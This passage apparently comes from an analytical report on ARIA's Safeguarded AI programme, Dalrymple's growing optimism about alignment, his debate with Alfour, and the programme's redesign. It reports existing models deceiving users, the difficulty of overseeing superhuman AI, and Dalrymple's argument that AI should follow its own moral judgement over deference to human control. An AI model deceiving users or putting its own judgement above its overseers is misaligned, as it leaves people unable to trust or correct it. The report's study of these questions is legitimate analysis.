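He also hoped in mid-2026 that people could hand alignment research to AI within the year. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. AI can already speed up work on known problems, but it is not yet good at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the best model agreed with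 experts about pairs of safety proposals 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for random choice.

### Why others were not convinced

#### Judging a model by talking to it

Alfour's most serious objection concerned the source of Dalrymple's confidence. Dalrymple said that existing benchmarks measured goodness badly, and that people with more than 1,000 hours of experience could get a good sense of a new model in about two hours of conversation. Alfour answered that such people also change, coming to share a model's vocabulary and associations, and may end up learning more about themselves than about the model. He would have given more weight to judgements based on classifying what models did in many realistic moral situations.

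A simple calculation shows why this matters. To move from 45% to 6.5%, the middles of Dalrymple's two ranges, somebody using Bayes' rule would need evidence of this strength:

*(0.45/0.55) ÷ (0.065/0.935) ≈ 12*

To justify the whole change, the evidence would have to be about 12 times as likely if AI is going to be safe as if it is going to cause extinction. Suppose, to simplify, that truly wise models would be safe and that models which only imitate wisdom would not. If a wise model would always impress him and an imitator would do so 90% of the time, the conversations should lower his estimate only from 45% to about 42%. They could justify the whole change only if an imitator would impress him less than one time in ten. That is a lot to assume, since models learn by imitating human writing, including that of wise people.

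Dalrymple's conversations with models were only part of his evidence. He accepted in the debate that his reliance on them should make some people very suspicious, and said that he would have been one of those people in 2024. In mid-2026 he told listeners not to update their views based on his conviction.

#### Is there one thing to discover?

Alfour also denied that humans or AI had found any natural abstraction of goodness. If morality were like calculus, he argued, people would have an agreed definition of it and reliable methods for solving whole classes of moral problems. Instead they still disagree about abortion, eugenics and prison. Dalrymple replied that mathematicians calculated areas and volumes for many centuries before they had a formal definition of an integral. He predicted that AI would help clear up much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas by 2032. People will have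 to decide how far to trust AI before they can check his view against that prediction.

Alfour thought most of what people have learned about goodness is in the institutions they have built, rather than in any individual's character. He thought most people who seem decent would be terrible rulers with enormous power, and he expected the same of Claude or a society of Claudes. Dalrymple agreed that no single AI should have that much power, but did not expect any to get it, because millions of copies of Claude were already running and none had much advantage over the others.

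#### Models that still lie

Dalrymple and Alfour agreed that existing models often deceived their users. Alfour concluded that the models did not understand goodness. Dalrymple attributed the deception to reinforcement learning on coding tasks and to hostile instructions from the companies that deploy the models. He thought the models' underlying character was better than their behaviour. His view is hard to test because he can attribute good behaviour to a model's character and bad behaviour to its training.

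The disagreement had little effect on how Dalrymple would use AI. Alfour would not use Claude in critical systems, and neither would Dalrymple unless it was required to use formal verification tools. He said this was why he was still working on such tools.

#### AI that is smarter than its overseers

Several leading alignment researchers accept that the work has gone better than they feared but think the hardest part is still to come. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer in early 2026 that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger said the crucial problem would be overseeing systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found some oversight methods more successful than he expected, but thought many things would break once models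 far exceeded human ability.

The best reply is that developers have been able to learn from their mistakes. Garriga-Alonso argued that progress was smooth enough for developers to get alignment wrong many times without disaster, and Leike agreed that safeguards could improve step by step with the models. This works as long as people can recognise failures. A proof checker can detect an invalid proof however clever the AI that wrote it, but nobody has an equivalent tool for checking an AI's business strategy or moral advice.

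METR's October 2026 review of a risk report by Anthropic supports the more cautious researchers. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that this was right, but more because the models' capabilities were still limited than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. The low risk in July 2026 is therefore weak evidence that alignment will hold as models become more capable.

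At the end of the year, experts still disagreed widely about the risk of human extinction from AI. In October, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, at least ten times Dalrymple's figure.

### Did his optimism change the programme?

Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, about six months before ARIA announced that it had cancelled the machine-learning award, so a more hopeful view could have driven the decision. But Dalrymple let the £18 million competition open on 25 June, after his views had begun to change, so his new hope did not immediately lead him to drop the plan.

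When Dalrymple explained the cancellation in November, his reasons were all about capabilities, and ARIA published nothing about models having better values. He still wanted strong human oversight and checks that an AI would find hard to cheat, as someone who distrusts AI would.

He may have had reasons that he did not give, but the argument for cancelling most of the award did not depend on his becoming less pessimistic. If he had still put the risk of extinction at 45% in November 2025, he would have had the same grounds for expecting general models to become good at writing proofs, and the gatekeeper could still have checked those proofs without anyone having to trust the models.

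The plan for a secure facility is a possible exception, since somebody who expects hostile AI has more reason to want a place to contain it. But by mid-2026 Dalrymple had another reason not to worry about containment, which he called the easy part. He expected AI companies to achieve the necessary security within a few years because they have to protect themselves from espionage, and that forecast doesn't depend on the AI being well intentioned.

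The move to cybersecurity makes sense whether or not one is hopeful about aligning language models. ARIA was concerned that people could obtain dangerous AI, and a criminal can misuse a model however well its developer trained it. His loss of hope in an international agreement had more to do with alignment, but mainly with what companies and governments believed about it.

#### What he said in January 2026

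The best evidence that his optimism affected the programme comes from his dialogue with Vals. His list of ways to reduce AI risk began with building tools that Claude Opus 4.5 could already use. He said these would lead to an ecosystem in which huge numbers of agents worked together on verified software, hardware and physical systems. He added, "This is the direction I'm taking my ARIA programme."

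He considered Opus 4.5 close enough to being good that he wanted AI to improve faster. He argued that open-weight models were already close to being very dangerous, so the world needed aligned AI quickly to rebuild critical software before attacks came. He thought formal verification would help remove the remaining mistakes and deceptions.

This changed the toolkit's purpose. In 2024 Dalrymple wanted proofs so that people could get useful work out of an AI that might be their enemy. In January 2026 he also wanted proofs to help AIs with good intentions work more reliably. He thought people should trust such AIs to have "their heart in the right place" but shouldn't rely on them to avoid mistakes.

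The change is hard to see in the programme's technical plans because the same software serves both purposes. Dalrymple had announced the larger toolkit two months earlier, for reasons of capability. His January statement is good evidence that optimism gave him another reason for the new direction, but it does not show that he would have chosen a different direction without that optimism.

#### The change of director

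ARIA has not linked Dalrymple's departure as director to his views on alignment. In its notice, ARIA wrote that he had decided to become Technical Advisor and that the Tooling teams' contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same. It chose Ammann because she had already been running the programme with him and knew its technical work and its teams.

His departure also fits ARIA's normal practice. Programme directors usually serve three years, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), and Dalrymple left after almost three. ARIA can extend an appointment by two years, which would have been long enough for him to stay until the programme ends in December 2027. Neither he nor ARIA has explained why he did not stay.

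His new interests are a plausible reason. He told The Cognitive Revolution that much of his work outside ARIA over the previous year had been on system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's character. He was also developing what he calls "alignment with awakening", which would train AI on humanity's wisdom traditions. Someone who has come to believe that AI can be wise may well prefer working on that to containing unwise AI. But this is an inference from what he did next, and the end of a normal term would explain the timing on its own.

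#### What Ammann's thesis assumes

Ammann did not give better alignment as a reason for rewriting the thesis. Her plan assumes that AI agents can be very useful in formal verification without people having to trust them blindly. She also planned to keep monitoring whether alignment methods still work as AI advances or developers adopt very different kinds of AI. One of her open questions is whether frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030".

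The word "steerable" points to a deeper difference between Ammann and Dalrymple. In mid-2026 Dalrymple argued that training AI to defer to human control had once been important but was now a mistake, and that AI should use its own moral judgement. He told Vals that he did not want recognisably human systems to keep control of the long-term future. Ammann wants people to keep steering AI agents, and scientists to use AI without giving up control to systems they can't explain. She also asks how institutions can absorb the new technology without people losing the means they now have to keep those institutions working in their interests.

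Others connected with the programme were moving away from Dalrymple's view. ARIA had appointed Yoshua Bengio as Scientific Director in 2024. By December 2026 he had written an open letter asking workers at frontier AI companies to consider leaving, according to *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026). The letter was part of a wider effort to slow the release of increasingly unsafe models and gain time to develop AI that is safe by design.

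## Were practical setbacks part of the reason?

Practical difficulties probably made some of the changes more attractive, but ARIA has published nothing showing that the programme was failing. In mid-2026 the programme's theory and software were close to their original schedule. The schedule itself was the weak point, because the three arms depended on one another and the most important pieces would have been combined only months before the programme ended.

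### What ARIA planned and what it had by 2026

ARIA's calls for proposals account for most of the programme's £59 million. Besides the £3.5 million for the first year of theory and £14.2 million for software and interfaces, Dalrymple expected to spend £1.9 million on a second year of theory. ARIA later offered £3.4 million for up to 18 months of sociotechnical research, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. These sums bring Tooling to roughly £23 million, compared with about £19 million for Machine Learning and £13.5 million for Applications. Theory accounted for less than a tenth of the £59 million.

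| Work | Original plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 10 to 16 projects, and a full definition of the modelling languages by September 2026 | ARIA funded 22 projects; in mid-2026 Dalrymple still expected the definition in September |
| Applications, first phase | Call in May 2024 | Call on 7 August 2024 |
| Software and interfaces | Call later in 2024 | Call on 11 February 2025, with work due to finish in about September and December 2027 |
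| Machine Learning | Research from early 2026 | ARIA cancelled it before choosing a team |
| Applications, second phase | Decision in early 2026 | ARIA cancelled it in early 2026 |

The early delays were small. ARIA published the applications call about three months late and the software call at least six weeks late, but it opened the £18 million machine-learning competition on the planned day. Other ARIA programmes were also delayed. According to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025), only three of its seven programmes were under way by March 2025, although it had aimed for six by the previous December. ARIA attributed this to early lessons from its tendering.

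In mid-2026 Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that the programme had so far funded mostly theory. People had started to write code, but there was no world-modelling tool that anyone could try. This was roughly what ARIA had asked for. Under the February 2025 call, software teams were to spend their first year working out with the theorists what the software had to do. ARIA would then decide whether each team should go on to build it. The projects were due to start in June 2025, so even early code in mid-2026 was on time.

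ARIA's spending also suggests that it was expanding this work. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) lists January–March payments of about £397,000 to Ink & Switch, which develops GAIOS, and £196,000 to Obsidian Systems, which documented the geolog prototype. In January ARIA also more than doubled a grant to Topos Research UK, where Myers leads the theory project on combining systems, to £1.07 million. The entries don't name the programme, so some of the money may have been for other work.

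The most important piece of theory was a thesis, hundreds of pages long, on how to build large world models out of many kinds of mathematics. Dalrymple expected it to come out in September 2026, when the 2024 plan required it. In December, ARIA announced the cybersecurity projects on its programme page but did not mention the thesis there. Its absence is weak evidence of a delay, since the researchers could have published it elsewhere.

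It is also easier to deliver a thesis on time than to deliver a useful one. In 2024 Dalrymple listed more than 20 kinds of model that he hoped the new language would cover, including differential equations with random jumps, games with many players, and language models. The number of these that the thesis covers matters more than its length or date.

### Behind schedule, or overtaken?

Dalrymple believes the programme met all its deadlines but was still too late. In mid-2026 he still expected useful tools at the end of 2027, in line with the original timetable and at the early end of the 5 to 10 years he had forecast in 2022. But he now thought that preventing the deployment of extremely dangerous AI required the method to be ready already.

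ARIA's statements fit this account. In July 2025 it wrote that the programme would lay the foundations for AI automation "over the next 10–30 years". By November it had cancelled the machine-learning arm because Dalrymple expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon. ARIA had reported no missed milestone in the meantime. Even if every call had gone out on time, the software might have been ready only a few months earlier in 2027, still too late by the standard Dalrymple applied in 2026.

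He judged his 2022 forecast generously, though. The forecast was for a method that could make powerful AI safe to use, and the tools due in 2027 are only one part of that method. The programme no longer has a team whose job is to train a certified controller. Nothing due by the end of 2027 comes close to the much larger final goal he described in April 2024, which was a combined model of every process that matters for protecting humanity from catastrophe. A worldwide network of AI systems would use the model to keep one another's actions within agreed limits on risk.

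The forecast is therefore still untested, as is Connor Leahy's estimate of 30 to 60 years, which would put completion between 2052 and 2082. Dalrymple can fairly claim that the toolkit was on schedule in mid-2026, but not that the whole method was.

### Arms that had to wait for one another

Applications teams started work long before they could use the programme's tools. Their first phase was due to end in March 2026, six months before the theorists were to finish defining the language and about 18 months before the main software would be complete. Dalrymple planned it this way so that the toolmakers would learn what users needed. But in the 2024 thesis he also said he had not yet worked out how each part of the programme could begin while it waited for the others.

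The second phase would have made the problem worse. Full-time teams would have started in 2026 and tried to build deployable products while the software was still unfinished. They would also have needed methods from the machine-learning organisation, which was to start work at about the same time. ARIA cancelled that organisation a few months before it dropped the second phase, so the teams would have had to train and certify their own controllers or find someone else to do it. ARIA's earlier decision had therefore created a good practical reason to drop the second phase.

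ARIA did not give this reason when it cancelled the phase, but under the new design, applications no longer depend on ARIA's tools. Ammann wrote in May 2026 that Tooling would make long-term technical bets, while Applications would "apply current capability to consequential real-world problems". Cybersecurity teams can begin with existing proof checkers and AI models, and their projects will not fail if ARIA's own software is late. The design is good indirect evidence that waiting for tools had been a problem, though it doesn't show how much that problem influenced ARIA's decision.

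### Doubts about the original method

A more serious setback would be evidence that the gatekeeper could not work. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Dalrymple for The Cognitive Revolution, raised several common doubts about it. Ammann and Dalrymple have partly conceded these doubts in writing.

#### Can a world model be accurate enough?

Labenz worried that a world model only moves the uncertainty, because people who don't know whether to trust an AI would have to decide whether to trust the world model instead.

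Dalrymple relied mainly on the relevant physics being well tested. He also gave an example of a proof that doesn't require predicting what a physical system will do from moment to moment. If engineers know how much energy the system contains, they may be able to show that a dangerously large fluctuation is extremely unlikely. He accepted that some of the relevant science is not yet in a form that computers can calculate with.

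His 2024 plan also let engineers give a range for any number they were unsure of. The disadvantage is a weaker guarantee. Take again the machine whose disturbance starts at 2 and is equally likely to be multiplied by 0.5 or 1.4 at each step. If the engineers know these numbers exactly, they can certify that the chance of reaching 100 is at most 0.34%. Suppose they know only that the larger multiplier is between 1.2 and 1.6. The formula V = (x/100)^0.67 is a valid certificate for the whole range, because even in the worst case its average factor per step is:

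*½ × 0.5^0.67 + ½ × 1.6^0.67 ≈ 0.999*

V now starts at 0.02^0.67, or about 0.07, so the certified limit rises from 0.34% to about 7%. The guarantee now accounts for the engineers' uncertainty, but it is about 20 times weaker and may be useless to the machine's owner. Better measurements would strengthen it, if the owner can get them.

The SAILS team's trouble with incomplete data and unwritten rules is the closest thing to a practical setback in the programme's published material. It suggests that the hard part of modelling a supply chain is finding out what people do, which can't be worked out from well-tested physics. But ARIA presents SAILS as a success on its programme page and has not linked these difficulties to its decision to cancel the second phase.

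#### Do proofs about neural networks scale?

Labenz also thought it was very hard to prove much about even a small neural network. One reason is the number of cases to check. In a common type of network, each unit is either on or off for a given input, and the network is easy to analyse as long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same. A network with 20 such units has at most about a million patterns, which a computer can check one by one. A network with 100 units could have as many as 10^30, too many for any computer to check this way. Verification software therefore has to rule out huge groups of patterns at once, which becomes harder as networks grow.

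Dalrymple replied that the programme needs proofs only about small networks that each do one job. But in 2024 he had also wanted the modelling language to handle networks with about 100 million parameters without treating them as black boxes.

By May 2026, Ammann had accepted that it might not be feasible to find an explicit proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. Her alternative was neural certificates, which make the search easier but require the checker to analyse two networks instead of one.

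Several of the theory projects study such certificates. Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, for example, works on supermartingales, which are quantities that, like V, never rise on average. But the best test of this doubt would have been a certified controller from the machine-learning arm, and ARIA cancelled that arm before anyone had built one.

#### Can people specify harm?

Labenz believed Amazon's proof that one cloud customer cannot break into another's part of the system, but could not see how accumulating such proofs would make society as a whole safe.

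Dalrymple responded by proposing to prove that systems can do only a few harmless things, instead of trying to define every kind of harm. For example, people could verify that an automated factory makes only protective equipment and use that equipment against any virus, rather than verify that a genetic sequence isn't a virus. He thought safety cases were possible for narrow uses where people can reliably audit the definition of a hazard.

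This is a reasonable answer for a factory or a firewall, but the condition excludes many of the most valuable uses of AI, because nobody has an auditable list of all the ways business advice or a new scientific idea might cause harm. This limits how much of the economy the method could cover, even if it works perfectly in narrow cases.

#### Did these doubts change the plan?

These difficulties make cybersecurity a sensible choice. Software needs little separate modelling and usually contains no neural network, and "this program never reads another program's memory" is much easier to define than "nobody is harmed".

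But Dalrymple knew all this in 2024, when ARIA excluded verified software from the applications call, so the doubts alone cannot explain why ARIA reversed that decision in 2026. Neither ARIA nor Dalrymple has described a failed experiment. ARIA wrote in November 2025 that its conviction in the programme's vision was "unchanged", and Dalrymple still considered the original method technically possible in mid-2026.

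### Changes in the organisation

#### Founding a secure non-profit

ARIA expected a lot from the winner of the machine-learning award. In 2024 Dalrymple wondered whether the programme would "attract strong enough participants" to do this work in the UK. That August, ARIA began looking for potential members of a founding team. ARIA described the £18 million as money to "kickstart" the research, and the winner would have had less than two years to work before the programme ended.

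New institutions can take a long time to set up, as ARIA itself did. The government launched the agency in January 2023, and its first programme projects began 18 months later, in July 2024. A non-profit that started in early 2026 and took as long would have begun its research in mid-2027. The comparison is rough, since ARIA first had to hire directors and run competitions, but the non-profit had its own problems, including the need for world-class security and a shortage of AI researchers willing to work in secrecy.

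ARIA appears to have wanted more applicants. It accepted late entries to the first phase to make the award "as accessible as possible to strong applicant teams", according to Tech Nation's copy of the notice. Dalrymple also came to expect that he would choose nobody. Both facts would fit a weak field of applicants, but he recalled that the conversation about stopping took place "so close to applications closing", so he may not have seen the final proposals. His stated reason was that a dedicated team had become less valuable. The difficulty of founding the organisation probably lowered his expectations, but no public evidence shows that it was the deciding factor.

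#### New executives

Kathleen Fisher became chief executive in February 2026, according to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). She could not have decided to cancel the machine-learning award, because her predecessor, Ilan Gur, had approved the cancellation the previous autumn.

Her influence on the move to cybersecurity is more plausible, though the only evidence for it is her background and the timing. She specialises in formal methods and had led HACMS, and ARIA announced the move at about the time she arrived. But Dalrymple had proposed a verified firewall while she was still the incoming chief executive, and ARIA has not said that she chose the new direction.

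The evidence for Ant Rowstron's influence is stronger. He joined as ARIA's first chief technology officer in June 2025, the month the £18 million competition opened, and according to Dalrymple, he suggested stopping it. Without Rowstron, ARIA might have completed the selection and then rejected every applicant, so his arrival may have changed the timing more than the result.

ARIA was not short of money. It spent £152.3 million in 2025–26, well below its limit of £183.9 million, and it kept the £18 million in the programme. It also began to evaluate every programme annually, but did not link the changes at Safeguarded AI to a poor result. It said the changes would strengthen "the technical foundations and tooling needed for future approaches". A sceptic could take this to mean that the foundations were weak, but it also describes where the £18 million went.

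#### A new research area

ARIA has not explained why it moved the programme from "Mathematics for Safe AI" to "Trust Everything, Everywhere". The programme was still in its old area when Ammann published her thesis in May 2026, so the move came after all the main changes and cannot have caused them.

The revision may be a result of practical setbacks. The new area aims to extend the kind of security that encryption provides online into the physical world. Alex Obadia, who directs its other programme, wants AI agents to negotiate and check one another's claims on people's behalf. Those agents would need proofs they can exchange and verify, which is much closer to what Ammann is building than to Dalrymple's original plan for a grid controller.
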